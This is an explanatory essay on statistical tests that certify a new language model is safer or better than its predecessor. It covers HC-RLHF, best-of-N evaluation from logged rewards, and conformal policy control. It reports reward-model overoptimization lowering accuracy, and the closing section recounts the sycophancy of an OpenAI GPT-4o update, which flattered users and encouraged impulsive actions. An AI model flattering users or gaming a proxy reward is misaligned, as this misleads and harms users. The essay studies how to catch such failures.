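| HC-RLHF compared with | Criterion | Llama-3.2-3B: better / worse | Qwen2.5-3B: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | Helpfulness | 87% / 11% | 87% / 12% |
| Fine-tuned starting model | Harmlessness | 85% / 7% | 81% / 11% |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 55% / 30% | 57% / 29% |
| Safe RLHF | Harmlessness | 46% / 29% | 49% / 33% |

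The improvement over the starting model is large on both criteria. The lead over Safe RLHF in harmlessness is only about two standard errors for each model.

### A threshold instead of a comparison

The certificate covers only whether the average cost is below $\tau$, not the improvement in the table. If the previous model had an average cost of −6, a new model with an average cost of −1 would pass at $\tau=0$ despite being more harmful. A less helpful model could also pass, because the test doesn't measure reward. When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the user may go back to the base model, but the test hasn't been run on the base model.

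The threshold is also hard to interpret. As with rewards, the Bradley–Terry loss does not make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses. Safe RLHF adds loss terms that raise the cost of harmful responses and lower the cost of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so a second cost model trained on the same labels could put zero somewhere else.

A developer could avoid both problems without extra labels by having the old and new models answer the same test prompts and computing an upper bound on the average difference in cost, new minus old. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels in the subtraction, and a bound below zero certifies that the new model is less harmful than its predecessor according to the cost model.

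Such a test would still inherit the cost model's mistakes. If the cost model wrongly scores some harmful responses as harmless, new prompts can't expose the error, because the same model scores the new responses. Someone has to judge at least some of the responses directly.

### Certifying a gain from logged rewards

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses observed rewards to test a new policy directly against its predecessor. It considers a company that uses another firm's model and cannot retrain it or see its probabilities, such as a car manufacturer with a third-party voice assistant. The company has logs with one response and one reward per prompt. It wants to draw $N$ responses to each prompt and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. The reference policy is $N=1$.

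Reusing the logged rewards requires the ratio of each response's probability under best-of-$N$ to its probability under the reference. The company can calculate this ratio without knowing either probability. Suppose a response scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the model's responses to the same prompt. It wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $F^{N-1}$, and it could be any of the $N$ draws. If exact repeats are rare, the ratio is therefore

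$$w=N F^{N-1}.$$

For $N=8$, a response with the median score has a weight of 0.06, one at the 90th percentile 3.8, and the best possible response 8. No weight can exceed $N$, whereas weights calculated from token probabilities can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

To estimate $F$, the company draws extra responses and scores them with the reward model, which needs no human labels. Suppose $N=3$ and a logged response scores higher than six of nine extra ones. The chance that two of the nine, picked at random, both score lower is 15/36, so the estimated weight is $3\times15/36=1.25$. This estimate is unbiased, whereas $3\times(6/9)^2=1.33$ would be too high on average.

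The estimate of best-of-$N$'s value is doubly robust. For each prompt, it adds a weighted correction to a predicted reward:

$$\psi_N=\hat v_N+w\,(y-\hat y),$$

where $\hat v_N$ is the average predicted reward of the winner over all groups of $N$ responses in the pool, $y$ is the logged reward and $\hat y$ is the prediction for the logged response. As with the doubly robust estimator for trajectories, poor predictions don't bias the result.

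The gain over the reference is the average of $\psi_N-\psi_1$ across the prompts. The method estimates it for $N=2, 4, 8, \ldots, 256$ and subtracts a margin of $c$ standard errors from each estimate. For one test, $c=1.645$ would be enough, but all eight bounds have to hold at once. To find $c$, the method multiplies each prompt's deviation from the average gain by a random normal number, recalculates the eight standardized averages and records the largest. It repeats this 2,000 times and sets $c$ to the 95th percentile of the recorded values. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would need $c=2.5$. The simulation can give a smaller value because all eight estimates use the same prompts, so their errors tend to move together. The Safe Improvement rule then picks the $N$ with the highest lower bound, or $N=1$ if no bound is positive.

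### When the score rises and accuracy falls

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. Three small models each generated 512 responses to each of 1,319 test prompts. When the OASST reward model chose the best of $N$ responses, the average score of the chosen response kept rising with $N$, while accuracy peaked and then fell. At $N=256$, Gemma-2-2B was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than at $N=1$, but Llama-3.2-3B was 0.5 points less accurate and Qwen3.5-4B 1.5 points less. Qwen3.5-4B was most accurate at $N=1$. With a better reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, choosing from 256 responses raised the accuracy of all three models by 3 to 24 points.

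To test the selection rules, the experimenters used 3,973 other prompts and revealed the reward of one random response to each. They repeated this 100 times and measured the accuracy of each selected $N$ on the test prompts. The table gives results for the OASST reward model:

| Selection rule | Qwen3.5-4B: selections worse than $N=1$ | Qwen3.5-4B: average change in accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: average change in accuracy |
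|---|---|---|---|
| Always $N=256$ | 100% | −1.50 points | +4.23 points |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 73% | −0.82 | +4.51 |
| Safe Improvement, doubly robust | 14% | −0.19 | +3.98 |
| Safe Improvement, weighted rewards only | 1% | 0.00 | +3.25 |

Choosing the highest estimate was usually harmful for Qwen3.5-4B even though the estimates were nearly unbiased, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The Safe Improvement rule led to harmful choices far less often, but the rate was still 14%, well above the 5% it should allow.

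The no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, and 3,973 prompts are too few for it to hold at $N=256$. Nearly all the weight then falls on a few logged responses, which carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. The 95% doubly robust intervals for Qwen3.5-4B at $N=256$ contained the true value only 85% of the time. One likely cause is that so few influential responses often include no large prediction error, which makes the estimated variance too small. Adding $N=512$ to the candidates raised the share of harmful selections from 14% to 33%.

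The version that uses weighted rewards without predictions was safer because its intervals were much wider, but the wide intervals also made it miss real improvements. When Skywork scored the responses of Qwen3.5-4B, a gain of 3.1 points was available. This version gained 0.4 points on average, while the doubly robust version gained 2.2. A developer who wants fewer harmful selections without such wide intervals could limit the list to small values of $N$, where the logs contain more information.

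### Limiting a new model instead of rejecting it

A failed safety test normally leaves the developer with the old model, even if a more cautious version of the new one would have been acceptable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, look for such a version automatically. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose rate of constraint violations is at most the user's tolerance $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi_1$ whose risk is unknown. They then cap the new policy's probabilities relative to the old one's:

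$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a|x)\;\propto\;\min\{\pi_1(a|x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a|x)\}.$$

Suppose there are three possible responses, and only the third violates the constraint:

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 (violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Capped at $\beta=1$ | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| Capped at $\beta=2$ | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Optimized policy | 10% | 40% | 50% |

For a tolerance of 10%, the largest acceptable cap is about 1.11. At $\beta=0.2$ or below, the capped policy is identical to the safe one.

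The developer can deploy the capped policy by rejection sampling. At $\beta=1$, the system draws from the optimized model, always accepts the first or second response, and accepts the third 10% of the time, so it keeps 55% of its draws. This requires the probabilities that both models assign to each response, which a developer can calculate for its own models.

The developer doesn't know which responses violate the constraint in general, so the cap has to come from data. People or an automatic check record the violations in a sample of the safe policy's responses. The algorithm starts with a very small cap and raises it step by step. At each step it weights the recorded violations by the probability ratio between the capped policy and the policy that generated them. It also adds one imaginary response with the worst possible loss and the largest plausible weight. With normalized weights $\tilde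 w_i$, recorded losses $\ell_i$ and a maximum loss $L_{\max}$, the condition is

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\ell_i+\tilde w_{\max}L_{\max}\le\alpha.$$

The algorithm stops at the first cap that fails and uses the last one that passed. It doesn't try larger caps, because risk may not rise steadily with the cap and a later pass could be luck. The imaginary response affects the estimated risk most in small samples. If the recorded weights average 1 and the largest is 5, the imaginary response adds 4.8 percentage points with 100 recorded responses and 0.5 with 1,000.

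The theorem limits the expected loss. For losses between 0 and 1, it is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration response is replaced. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the limit is 14.5%. The bound holds for finite samples, unlike the guarantee for best-of-$N$. But the exact weights take too much computation, so the practical algorithm approximates them.

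A limit on the average is also weaker than one that holds with high confidence. A method that returned a policy with a 55% violation rate for one data set in ten and a 5% rate for the other nine would have an expected rate of 10%. Prinster and colleagues draw this distinction when comparing their method with Seldonian algorithms. They cite the 2015 paper as earlier work, but their proof comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to limit the expected error in the next case. Like HC-RLHF, their method limits constraint violations but doesn't guarantee that the new policy earns more reward than the old one.

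An experiment on medical question answering tested the underlying statistical method without capping a policy. The method removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and kept the share of false claims among the remaining ones at or below the target. It retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. In another experiment, a learner chose which data points to collect for three prediction problems. The cap kept constraint violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without a cap.

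The experiment closest to training a chatbot used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to train a transformer with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols. Some sequences were ruled out as infeasible. Without a cap, more than 80% of the model's proposals became infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The experiment gives little indication of how much improvement would remain under a strict limit, because the model is tiny and those tolerances are far higher than a chatbot developer would accept for harmful answers.

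### The number of labels a test needs

A developer can pay people to label the new policy's responses or reuse logged labels of the old policy's responses. Dividing the number of logged labels by the average squared importance weight, which is $N^2/(2N-1)$ for best-of-$N$, gives a rough effective sample size. For the 3,973 labels in the GSM8K experiment, this is about 2,980 at $N=2$, 930 at $N=8$ and 31 at $N=256$.

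The doubly robust estimate uses predictions to get more from the same labels. For Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST reward model, its typical error at $N=256$ was 0.058. Averaging the correctness of fresh best-of-256 answers would reach the same precision with at most 75 labels. Across the six combinations of model and reward model, the equivalent number of labels is between 24 and 156. This comparison doesn't count the labels from another 3,500 prompts that the experiment used to fit its predictions.

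Reusing logs can still take less work if users have already supplied the rewards, and the same logs serve for all eight values of $N$. It is much less practical for a retrained model, whose weights are not bounded by $N$. The average squared weight is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the new model's divergence from the old one. At a divergence of 10, it takes about 22,000 logged labels to provide as much information as one fresh label. The cap in conformal policy control limits this problem by keeping the deployed policy close enough to the old one for the logs to remain useful.

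The number of fresh labels needed depends on what the developer wants to certify. Suppose annotators compare the two models' answers and truly prefer the new model's 55% of the time. A test at 95% confidence then needs about 620 comparisons to have an 80% chance of certifying the improvement. If they prefer the new model's answers 52% of the time, it needs about 3,900. To show at the same confidence level that fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful, annotators must check about 3,000 responses without finding a harmful one. For one in 100,000, they must check about 300,000.

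The cost model scores HC-RLHF's 4,000 test responses, so the method needs no human labels for them, but its certificate therefore covers only the learned cost. The doubly robust estimate suggests a compromise in which the developer scores many fresh responses with the cost model, has people judge a random sample of them, and adds the average difference (human score minus cost-model score) to the average cost-model score. The new model wrote all the responses, so this estimate needs no importance weights. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost model's errors have one of 0.2, the same precision takes about a sixth as many human labels as human scoring alone, provided that cost-model scores are plentiful.

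### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

More labels wouldn't help if they measured the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had got through OpenAI's process for creating and testing model updates, which the report describes in detail, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted.

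In an earlier statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Suppose a release test had compared the share of answers that users rated positively, and flattery had raised it from 70% to 71%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so collecting a million ratings for each version would have been feasible. With that many ratings, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 0.1 percentage points, so the test would certify a gain of at least 0.9 points. The statistical conclusion would be correct, because users would in fact have rated the new version higher.

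A confidence bound could have stopped an update that looked better only because the sample was small. It couldn't have caught a real rise in short-term approval that came with harm over a longer period, or a kind of behaviour that none of the metrics recorded. A separate limit on sycophancy could have caught the problem, but only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy before the release. Detecting effects that build up over weeks would also require a trial that lasts weeks.

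OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o after widespread reports that the newer version was excessively flattering and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). If a test for sycophancy had returned No Solution Found before the release, users would have stayed on the earlier version.
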